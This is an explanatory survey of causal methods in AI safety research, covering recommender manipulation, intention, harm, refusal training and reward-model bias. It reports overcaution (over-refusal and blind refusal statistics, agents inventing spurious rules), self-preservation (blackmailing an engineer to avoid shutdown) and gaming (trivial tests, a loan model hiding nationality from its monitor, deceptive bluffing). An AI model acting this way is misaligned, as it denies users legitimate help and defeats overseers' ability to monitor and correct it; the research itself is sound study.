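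Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal and return more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever they see. During training, copies of the best recommenders periodically replace the worst, which favours those that make their users more predictable. They treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, since a recommender may fairly win loyalty through good service.

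They tried three ways of estimating the preferences that would have developed by default. One kept the initial preferences, another simulated random recommendations, and the third assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic gradually grew stronger. Over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy and no appreciable effect on loyalty. Simulating random recommendations worked slightly better than the others. But preferences still drifted, as they did to some extent even when the recommender chose articles at random.

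### Side effects, defaults and longer plans

That remaining drift is a side effect, and path-specific objectives don't prevent side effects. If the rant in the example got 0.60 clicks today instead of 0.40, its path-specific reward would be 1.05. The recommender would then choose it for today's clicks, but 60% of readers would still end up angry.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions, but admit that the posts someone finds most interesting may happen to be the ones that radicalize them. Stability also seems hard to prove, although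 one example is enough to show that a state is unstable.

A designer could penalize the recommender for any change in opinions, whether or not the change helps it reach its goal. In the blog series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues write that such penalties "try not to influence", while path-specific objectives "don't try to influence". A penalty would give the recommender a reason to stop people from developing new interests. A path-specific objective would not, but it wouldn't prevent echo chambers.

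The choice of default can also change the result. In the table, the report wins with either post as the default. But suppose that tomorrow the recommender shows a sequel to today's post. The report's sequel gets 0.4 clicks from everyone, while the rant's gets 0.9 from angry readers and 0.3 from calm ones. If the report is the default, it scores 0.90 and the rant 0.76. If the rant is the default, the report still scores 0.90 but the rant scores 1.06, because the score is then calculated with the level of anger the rant would cause, whichever post is shown. A company that used its current, inflammatory recommender as the default could end up with another inflammatory one.

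When an agent's actions have effects over several steps, even experiments can't always identify the path-specific effect. Loyalty is a recanting witness, since a good post makes a user return more often, which leads directly to more clicks but also exposes him to more posts that may change his opinions. The designer can calculate the effect in a simulator, but for real users she has to make further assumptions. According to Farquhar and colleagues, their approximations remove the control incentive even when the estimates are inaccurate, as long as the action being scored doesn't affect those estimates.

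Cutting a path can also remove influence that people want. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses path-specific objectives to prevent deception in two small games. In one, a player who is usually strong but sometimes weak can defend or retreat. An opponent attacks if it sees a retreat. The player gets a reward of 2 for not being attacked and 1 for choosing the action that suits its type. When weak, it can get 2 by bluffing with a defense or 1 by honestly retreating, so it learns to bluff. If training no longer counts the opponent's reaction, the player learns to retreat when weak.

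In the other game, a player helps someone guess a number and can earn a reward only through that guess. This player learned nothing under the same method, because it removed honest advice along with lies. An AI tutor would have the same problem if its designer declared all of a pupil's beliefs delicate. Sahbane and colleagues got better results by checking each policy and rejecting the deceptive ones, though they check every possible situation, which may not be practical outside small games.

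### When is an effect intended?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention similarly. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

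By this definition, the ordinary recommender in the table intends to make readers angry. The rant earns it 1.10, but if the report made the same readers angry, the report would earn 0.50 + 0.70 = 1.20.

The graphical test for intention is the same as for control incentives. An agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a directed path from its decision to its utility. But a control incentive concerns what optimal policies could gain or lose through a variable, while intention concerns the agent's reasons for its choice and depends on its beliefs. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill him in that way.

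If the rant gets 0.60 clicks today, the ordinary recommender has both those clicks and the anger the rant causes as reasons to choose it. The rant earns 1.30 in total. The report would earn 1.05 if it matched the rant's clicks today, 1.20 if it caused as much anger and 1.30 if it did both. Ward and colleagues count both outcomes as intended when neither is a sufficient reason on its own. The path-specific recommender intends only today's clicks, but it shows the same rant and makes its readers just as angry. A company that cares about this anger needs a rule about effects as well as means.

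Ward and colleagues also propose a test of intention that doesn't require access to an agent's beliefs. An observer guarantees an outcome regardless of what the agent does, then checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the test agrees with their main definition if the agent responds optimally to every such change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

In one trial of the test on GPT-4, a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user medical attention. In another trial, a user asked for a translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and the model provided one. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, the model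 refused. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But the added sentence also named the explosive, which may have alerted the model to what it was translating.

Even regular behaviour can give the wrong impression. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed an agent in a grid with two equally short routes to its goal, one of which contained a key that was useless because there was no door. The agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. An observer who didn't know the key was useless might conclude that the agent was collecting it as a means to something.

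### Harm that would have happened anyway

A company could also tell its recommender not to harm anyone, but it would need to define harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, so survival rates alone don't distinguish them. The first harms nobody, but the second kills some who would have lived without it, amounting to 10% of all patients.

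*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm in terms of what actually caused the outcome. Under this definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than both a default level of well-being and some outcome they could otherwise have had.

The two approaches disagree about a military drone that bombs a refugee camp, mistaking it for a nearby rebel camp. The rebels were about to attack and would have killed all the refugees. On the simple counterfactual definition, with not bombing as the default, the drone did no harm because the refugees would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the rebels didn't kill anyone. Given that fact, the refugees would have lived without the bomb, so the bomb caused their deaths and harmed them.

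Richens and colleagues also have a more general definition that follows chosen causal paths and can give the same answer in cases like this. Beckers and colleagues object that this definition doesn't specify how to choose the paths, which lets people tailor the result. Their own definition also requires a choice, since somebody has to set the default level of well-being. They accept, for example, that a customer who leaves no tip may harm a waiter in the United States but not in a country where waiters don't expect tips.

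The causal answer seems better for a rule about means. Suppose several recommenders would each show a user the same rant if the others didn't. Under the simple counterfactual definition, whichever one shows it does no harm.

### What can an observer infer from behaviour?

A company that cannot inspect its recommender's internal workings may still want to know whether the recommender is using opinions as a means, or what harm it expects to cause. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how much an observer can infer under favourable conditions. They assume that the agent has a causal model that correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in a familiar environment, and that it always chooses the best decision according to this model. The observer knows the circumstances, decisions and results in that environment, but not the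 model.

In their example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and the observer wants to predict its choice for patients taking another drug that keeps their blood pressure at a certain level. Under one causal model, treatment A would succeed for 20% of these patients and treatment B for 80%. Under another, A would succeed for 80% and B for 40%. Both models fit the existing data perfectly, so the observer can't tell which treatment the agent would choose.

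Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when the data rule out a decision after a known intervention of this kind. The data are more likely to rule one out if the new condition was already common in the familiar environment. If the observer and the agent know that some part of the environment will change but not how, the data can't rule out any decision.

They also consider whether an agent regards its decisions as fair, meaning that the results would be equally good if a person belonged to a different group. Suppose the results for one group average 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the agent's model, switching these people to the other group could change that average by anything from −0.7 to +0.3. This range always includes zero and always has a width of 1, so an observer can never conclude from such data that the agent considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them nearly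 fair.

Behaviour reveals somewhat more about how much harm an agent expects to cause. In the example by Richens and colleagues, 20% of patients die under each treatment, so for either one, the share who die but would have lived untreated must be between 0 and 20%. (The formula printed in the theorem gives 30% to 50% here, which doesn't fit the definition of harm.) More data of the same kind can't narrow this range. Bellot and colleagues show that an agent's future decisions can become easier to predict if an observer watches it in several environments or makes justified assumptions about the causal graph.

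### Applying this to language-model agents

Agents built on language models sometimes use forbidden means to complete a task. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested them on realistic tasks in which breaking a policy would help. Violations were rare overall. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful or indispensable increased violations more than raising the stakes did, which is consistent with agents responding partly to instrumental incentives. The study found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

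Nobody seems to have trained such an agent with a path-specific objective yet, though researchers still use causal influence diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalize the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), an agent draws a diagram of its task before acting and revises it along the way. The diagram may help the agent foresee bad consequences, but it doesn't change the reward the model was trained on.

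A path-specific objective needs a default action, which is hard to define for a language-model agent. A recommender chooses from a list, but such an agent can write almost anything, and its action is often only implicit in the text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) argues that it is often inadequate to ask what would have happened if the agent had produced a different token, or fragment of text. It proposes changing high-level features of the action instead. A designer might then ask what a user would have believed if the agent had given neutral advice, but she would still need a way to find out what the user believes.

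The closest existing method is MONA (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so an agent can gain by setting up an easy reward for later. Under MONA, each action receives only its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be, which must not depend on the action's observed consequences. Farquhar and colleagues use the same graphical test to prove that the agent then has no control incentive over later states and rewards. MONA restricts more than a path-specific objective, which would block only the paths through a delicate state and let the agent plan freely along the others.

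In one experiment, a Google Gemini model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. In another experiment, a model reviewed loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for references to nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to secretly encode nationality and use it in the decision, but MONA did not.

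MONA may also prevent an agent from discovering good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer into approving an action. MONA also doesn't help when the undesired behaviour is rewarded in a single step, as when an assistant agrees with a user's mistaken belief to get a better rating.

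## What models learn from examples of a rule

A developer can start from a sound causal norm and still end up with an assistant that follows a surface rule. Models learn largely from examples, where the reason for a response usually appears alongside irrelevant features.

Suppose a developer's norm is that abuse may make an assistant's reply curt but a mention of pensioners may not. She collects 100 abusive messages from a politics board, all of which happen to mention pensioners, and writes a curt reply to each. She adds 100 harmless messages from a cooking board, none of which mention pensioners, with friendly replies. All 200 examples comply with her norm, but they also comply with the rule "be curt to anyone who mentions pensioners", so the assistant can learn to reproduce the replies by following either one. It may well learn the rule about pensioners, since a single word is easier to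 detect than abuse.

She needs messages that have one feature without the other, such as friendly replies to harmless questions about pensions, because more examples of the same two kinds wouldn't help. If she replaces 10 of the 200 examples with messages like these, the rule about the mention gets those 10 wrong and the rule about abuse gets all 200 right. Only those 10 examples show which rule she meant. Even so, the assistant might learn the rule about the mention and memorize 10 exceptions.

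### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Developers teach models to refuse by training them on harmful requests paired with refusals, usually mixed with harmless requests paired with helpful answers. A harmful request might ask for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. The fakery is the reason to refuse, but the request also contains the phrase "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video. A model can come to associate these harmless parts of the request with refusing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls them "refusal triggers".

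The test used GPT-4o to remove the harmful content from each training request and keep the rest. A question about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". The test kept only the rewritten requests that GPT-4o would answer.

Before the refusal training, a version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these remnants. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all the remnants, which proves little because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything. But when harmless examples had four times the weight of harmful ones, the model refused 71% of the remnants. It refused only 45% of looser rewrites that dropped several details, so refusals became rarer as the requests grew less like the harmful ones.

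To address this problem, Xue and colleagues paired the remnants with helpful answers and used them as the harmless half of the training data. They compared these 248 matched examples with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca, a standard instruction dataset. The table gives results for the Llama 3 model.

| Test | Before refusal training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
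|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmful requests not refused | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The maths problems are puzzling because they have little in common with harmful requests. Perhaps the model trained on general examples learned to help only with requests that look like Alpaca's and to refuse everything else. Harmful requests and Alpaca instructions differ in many ways, and any of those differences would separate the two halves of the training data. Matched examples differ from harmful requests in almost nothing but the harm. The match also has to be close. When Xue and colleagues used rewrites that each dropped about one detail, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to 55%, nearly the rate with the general examples.

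With matched examples, over-refusal mostly stayed well above its original level in the paper's tables, although the paper describes it as falling below that level. They also made the model slightly less safe in this experiment, and more so in others. After reinforcement learning with matched examples, the same model failed to refuse 25% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 8% after training with general ones. The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a useless answer without such a phrase counted as help.

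All the models were small (7 or 8 billion parameters) and old (Llama 2 from 2023, and "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 from 2024).

### Refusing to help with bad rules

A current model is unlikely to refuse a school maths problem, but it may make a similar mistake about a subtler feature. Most people who ask for help evading a rule probably intend to do something wrong, so a model could learn to refuse any request that involves breaking a rule. But rule-breaking is a poor proxy for wrongdoing when the rule is unjust or absurd, or comes from someone with no right to impose it.

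Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested this on models that were current in April 2026, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. They had a model write 1,290 requests in which a user asks for help breaking a rule. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, ranging from governments to landlords and clubs. In the control cases, the rule was fair and properly applied. In the others, something undermined it:

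- The authority had no standing to impose it.
- Its content was indefensible.
- Somebody applied it unfairly, for example retroactively.
- The user had a compelling reason for an exception.

Automated checks removed cases in which the injustice was debatable or the user's method gave a separate reason to refuse, such as forgery.

Each request went to 18 model configurations. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each response gave usable advice, refused outright or deflected, for example by offering sympathy and suggesting a lawyer. Pattison and colleagues count deflections as refusals. By that measure, the models refused 14,650 of 19,430 requests to evade a bad rule, or 75.4%. They helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the control cases, so the quality of the rule made some difference.

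Many of the requests were for information that someone else could use to do harm, such as how to get past a security system. The models still refused 59.6% of the requests that didn't involve such information.

The GPT-5.4 versions helped with 8% to 11% of the requests to evade bad rules. Grok 4 helped with 58%, but also with a third of the requests to evade good rules, so it was more permissive without being much better at telling the two kinds of rule apart. Gemini and Claude came closest to the behaviour Pattison and colleagues wanted, though no model both helped often with evading bad rules and rarely with evading good ones.

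In more than half of the refusals, the judge found that the model had considered whether the rule deserved to be followed. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models can often recognize a bad rule and refuse anyway. The evidence for this is weaker than for the refusal rate, because human reviewers agreed closely with the judge about whether a response helped but found that the judge too often classified models as having considered the rule.

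Some of the refusals may also be reasonable. A model gets only one side of the story and can't check it, so it might suggest a lawyer to someone whose landlord may or may not be breaking the law. The judge found that about 70% of the unhelpful responses mentioned some harm separate from breaking the rule, such as legal exposure for the user. The researchers think this figure is too high, but even a much lower one would mean that some refusals had little to do with respect for rules. And since they tested finished models, they couldn't show that training examples had caused the pattern. The results are consistent with models having learned to react to rule-breaking as such, but a company might also have chosen to make its model this cautious.

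### Does it help to include the reason?

An example can show an assistant which feature matters by stating it. If the assistant in the example answers an insulting message with only "Here's your spreadsheet", anything in the message could explain the curt reply. Adding "and please drop the insults" indicates that the abuse is the reason.

Anthropic has tried something like this on more serious misconduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional tests in which a model has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In the best-known test, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

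The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant made the right choice in similar situations, but this reduced misconduct only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions about values, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant also made the right choice in these transcripts, but was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. Training on the best set reduced misconduct to about 3%.

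This is the main evidence for the advice to teach the reason as well as the behaviour. The amount of data doesn't explain the result, because the researchers found much the same when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. But the most effective instructions told the model to oppose deception, work within established rules, speak up about unjust ones and leave the final decision to humans. Responses written under those instructions may therefore differ in what the assistant does and in its tone, as well as in how much it explains. The ordinary responses also included some reasons. In a published sample, the assistant declines to sabotage a competitor because doing so would compromise its integrity.

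A more direct test would be to delete the explanations from the responses in the best set and leave the actions unchanged. If a model trained on the shortened responses still misbehaved only 3% of the time, the low rate would not depend on the explanations.

A second dataset gives better support. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to resist temptation itself. Training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1%. Transcripts resembling the tests took about 85 million tokens to achieve the same result, and the model trained on advice did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. A model trained on transcripts resembling the tests might learn to recognize the tests, but that is a much less likely explanation for the improvement when the training data consist of conversations about, say, how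 far a power company should automate its defences against hackers.

The quality of the advice was crucial. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, so practice at discussing dilemmas helped very little on its own. The rewriting could have improved the reasons, changed the advice, or both.

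A rival explanation is that the model learns what kind of character it is supposed to be. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of the stories narrated the AI's reasons, but Kutasov and colleagues say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. If so, a model could improve without learning why any particular action is wrong.

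In the experiments, models trained on well-written responses that include ethical reasoning generalised to new situations much better than models trained on bare examples of good behaviour. Nobody has yet isolated how much the reasons contribute, so the experiments don't establish that teaching the reasons caused the improvement.

### Inventing extra rules

Some rules are arbitrary conventions, so there is no reason behind them to teach. A newcomer to a café has to work out where the queue forms by watching other people, and may copy habits that nobody requires.

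In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model controls a newcomer in a simple grid world, such as a café or a bank, where a hidden rule applies. The rule might be that everyone must leave by the left door or move only on even-numbered turns. The newcomer has its own errands and sees a red cross over anyone who breaks the rule. After 200 steps, it keeps its final statement of the rule and tries to complete new errands without breaking the rule.

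Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of the test episodes in the familiar layout, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was working out the rule.

Li and colleagues also divided the models' final statements into separate rules. Of the rules Opus 5 inferred, 43% were spurious, meaning they were neither part of the real rule nor implied by it. Another 29% repeated the general instructions, and only a small fraction were correct or partly correct. In one case, Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but also added a compulsory route to the exit and several areas where nobody should stand.

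The 43% is a share of the rules Opus 5 stated, so it doesn't mean that the model misunderstood 43% of the communities. Opus 5 stated more rules than weaker models and still performed best. An unnecessary rule about where to stand may add a few steps, whereas a violation loses 20 points, twice the reward for completing a goal, so an agent has good reason to include too many rules rather than too few. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the rules into these categories. The study reports human checks of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores for overall accuracy, but not of its sorting.

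The models could have ruled out many of these invented rules by watching the others, but they made poor use of that evidence. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations and hardly at all after they saw others comply. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that people must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without a penalty, but revised its belief only after it was penalized itself.

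In another test, the researchers gave all the other characters a harmless shared habit, such as pausing after every step. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of eight rules and did worse on the other two. In one of those, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the actual rule, which was about a door.

These models inferred the rules during the task, without changes to their weights, so the results don't directly show what training on examples does. Li and colleagues did train one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and judge others' actions. Its success rate on rules it hadn't seen in training rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

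### How length comes to be rewarded

Developers also train assistants with a reward model, a program that scores replies. It learns from comparisons in which people, or sometimes other models, choose the better of two replies. Developers usually assume that the probability of choosing the first reply is s(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the replies' scores and s is the function from the example of the two lenders.

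Suppose people want complete answers, a complete answer deserves 2 points more than an incomplete one, and the complete answer in every pair is 100 words longer. People should then choose the complete answer 88% of the time, since s(2) = 0.88. A reward model that gives 2 points for completeness and one that gives 0.02 points per word predict these choices equally well. But the second model would give an assistant 2 points for adding 100 words of padding.

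If two features always occur together, no amount of data can separate their effects. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, rule this out with a condition they call latent positivity, which requires every combination of the relevant features to have some chance of appearing in the data. Ordinary data come close to violating this condition because short but complete answers are rare, as are informal answers to professional questions. When two features nearly always occur together, separating their effects takes a great deal of data.

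A reward model can also learn the wrong rule because of who supplies the preferences. Medical experts ask specialized questions, get answers full of jargon and tend to like them. The model may learn that jargon improves medical answers, although patients and other users would have chosen plainer ones. Expertise is a confounder because it influences both the question and the preference.

The bias need not favour long answers. In an experiment on mathematics described below, ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions.

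### Causal rubrics and split representations

One remedy is to add the missing combinations to the training data. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) ask a language model which qualities, such as accuracy or relevance, should determine the score for answers to a given question. The language model then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these qualities, changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.

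A rewrite may also change an answer's length, because clearer answers are often longer. The researchers therefore attach an unrelated question to pairs of answers and label each pair a tie. Neither answer helps with the new question, so the reward model has to ignore any other differences between them. Conveniently, nobody has to list the surface features in advance.

A version of the reward model based on Gemma-2-9B chose the better answer in 87.8% of comparisons on a standard benchmark, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier method with artificial pairs. The gains were largest on safety questions, but some versions did slightly worse on difficult chat questions. The reward model also beat the earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of superficial change, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions. Its accuracy still fell by about 20% when the researchers made such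 changes, compared with 22% for the earlier method.

Srivastava and colleagues prove that training of this kind can identify what matters even among many irrelevant features. The proof assumes that rewrites are perfect and that changing a relevant quality never changes a surface feature. Real rewrites violate the second assumption, as the researchers acknowledge when they explain why they need the ties. Even with the ties, a reward model could learn to ignore length when both answers are irrelevant to the question and still reward length when the answers are relevant.

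In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) change the reward model instead of the data. Their system, CausalRM, splits the model's representation of a reply into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and calculates the score from the causal part alone. Training limits how much information the causal part can hold. A second scorer is trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, and the system learns to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must still be enough to reconstruct the original representation, which prevents the system from discarding information.

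On mathematics problems, CausalRM's average score hardly varied with the length of the solution, while the other reward models gave longer solutions lower scores. Assistants trained with CausalRM solved 74% of the problems in the main tests, compared with 68% for those trained with an ordinary reward model.

Yang and colleagues also planted a surface feature in the training data by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred replies and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. The ordinary reward model's accuracy in the main tests was 11.4 points lower than when it was trained on clean data, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

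This success is hard to explain. In the altered training data the phrase predicts people's choices, and the system moves whatever predicts choices into the causal part of the representation, so it should have kept the phrase. The limit on information may have helped, since an earlier reward model with a similar limit but no split lost only 4.0 points. The comparisons can't guarantee that what ends up in the part labeled "causal" is actually causal, for the same reason that the lenders' files couldn't show which lender was fair.

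### What happens when developers penalize length

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that subtracting points for length, the most obvious remedy, can replace one bias with another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with a standard reward model and a per-token penalty, and repeated each run four times.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
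| Average length of a reply (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The replies became shorter, as intended. The model also became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Its score on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that score would have seen no problem. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy.

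Lamparth and colleagues explain this as pressure moving from one feature to another. Reward models give higher scores to confident replies as well as long ones, so an assistant that can no longer raise its score by writing more raises it by sounding sure. A simpler mechanism may also contribute, since hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" use tokens and a length penalty directly discourages them. Training with the penalty but without the reward model would help to separate the two effects.

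They count the loan reviewer in the MONA experiments, which learned to hide nationality from its monitor, as an earlier case of the same problem. The developer with the rule about pensioners could have a similar problem. If she penalizes negative replies to messages that mention pensioners, the assistant may become polite but still help these users less.

Developers usually check a correction by running the corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this check can't establish that the correction works. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test replies, which differ only in the assistant the developer starts from. Every score calculated from the test replies is therefore the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows how good each reply is. But training improves the first assistant cleanly, improves the second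 while increasing another bias, makes the third worse and gives it a new bias, and makes the fourth worse without a new bias.

A published correction for length bias reduced the average correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04 on one set of replies. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared replies to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of those four, the link between score and length was stronger than before the correction.

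To find out whether a correction worked, a developer has to train a model or select replies with both the old and the new reward model, then compare the results. She needs to measure the quality of the replies and any other features the new reward model might favor instead, at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported all of this. Even a developer who does it can rule out new biases only in the features she measured.

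## Testing whether a model responds to the feature or to what comes with it

A developer who can query her assistant can test what it responds to instead of inferring it from a log. She can take the message "My mother is a pensioner and wants to learn programming", replace "pensioner" with "nurse" and compare the replies. This is a counterfactual edit, which is meant to change one attribute of an input and leave everything else as it was. It amounts to an intervention on a single message.

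One pair of replies proves little, because replies are generated partly at random and may differ even when the message is the same. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, therefore compare many replies to each version. Suppose the developer collects 20 replies to the original message and 20 to the edited one. She measures how similar the original replies are to one another and how similar they are to the replies to the edited message, then calculates how far these two sets of similarities differ. Next she shuffles all 40 replies, splits them at random into two groups of 20 and recalculates the difference, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If the random splits rarely produce a difference as large as the first one, the edit probably changed the replies.

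This test works for any assistant that answers in text, even if its developer doesn't release its internal probabilities. But it detects only differences that the similarity measure picks up. A curt reply and a friendly one may score as almost identical if they recommend the same action, so a developer who cares about tone should score tone directly.

### Why an edit changes more than one thing

Replacing "pensioner" with "nurse" removes the mention of the group, but it also gives the mother a job, probably makes her younger and suggests professional training. Shuffling the replies can't show which of these changes affected them.

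Epidemiologists have a similar problem with medical treatments. In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) discuss a hospital where several surgeons perform the same operation. If a patient would do equally well with any of them, the effect of surgery on him has a single value. If he would do well with one and badly with another, it depends on who operates. The condition that the version makes no difference is called treatment variation irrelevance. For person *j*, treatment *a* and any two versions *k* and *k*′ of that treatment, it requires

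Y_j(*a*, *k*) = Y_j(*a*, *k*′).

In the running example, *j* is a message, *a* is the mention of pensioners and *k* is the wording, such as "is a pensioner", "has retired" or "draws her state pension". The condition holds if the outcome is the same for every wording. It can hold for one outcome and fail for another. For example, the wording might affect how many courses the assistant recommends but not whether it recommends any.

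*On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* disputes part of this approach, arguing that the logic of counterfactuals does not need to change when versions of a treatment have side effects. A tester can leave that dispute open because she has to say which wordings she tried either way.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that counterfactual edits to prompts generally violate treatment variation irrelevance, the assumption that different versions of a treatment have the same effect. A tester can see which words an edit replaced, but not everything it changed in how the model reads the prompt. She can define the edit more narrowly, try many wordings to check that the effect is stable, or settle for an average over wordings. VanderWeele and Hernan think people often need such an average, because a patient who can't choose his surgeon wants to know how the operation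 turns out with the surgeons he might get. A developer can't choose how users mention pensioners either, so she could take her wordings from real messages.

The source of the rewrites can reverse a result. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) estimated the effect of longer written reasoning twice, once with each model paraphrasing its own reasoning and once with a single model doing all the rewriting. The sign of the effect differed in 18 of 52 comparisons. The single model's long versions were also typically 17% to 45% longer than the models' own, so the two sets of rewrites didn't make quite the same change.

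A tester who can't edit messages may try to estimate the effect of a mention from existing ones. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes two such effects. The natural effect includes the effect of whatever usually comes with the mention, such as abuse. The isolated effect is the difference the mention makes when the rest of the text has the same distribution in messages with and without it.

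Estimating the isolated effect of a mention requires a numerical summary of the rest of each message. A crude summary may leave out something that affects the reply, such as sneering. A very detailed one may almost indicate whether the mention is present, which leaves few comparable messages without it. Editing avoids this trade-off because the tester creates the comparison messages herself, but she may make mistakes in the edits.

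### Using paraphrases as a control

Models also react to changes in wording that shouldn't matter. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each counterfactual edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text's tokens. If the paraphrase alters the answers as much as the edit does, the tester has no good reason to think the edited attribute caused the changes.

They tried this on 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender was not clinically relevant. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions and could easily be due to chance. A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answers less often, but slightly more often after the gender swap (7.4%) than after the paraphrase (6.0%).

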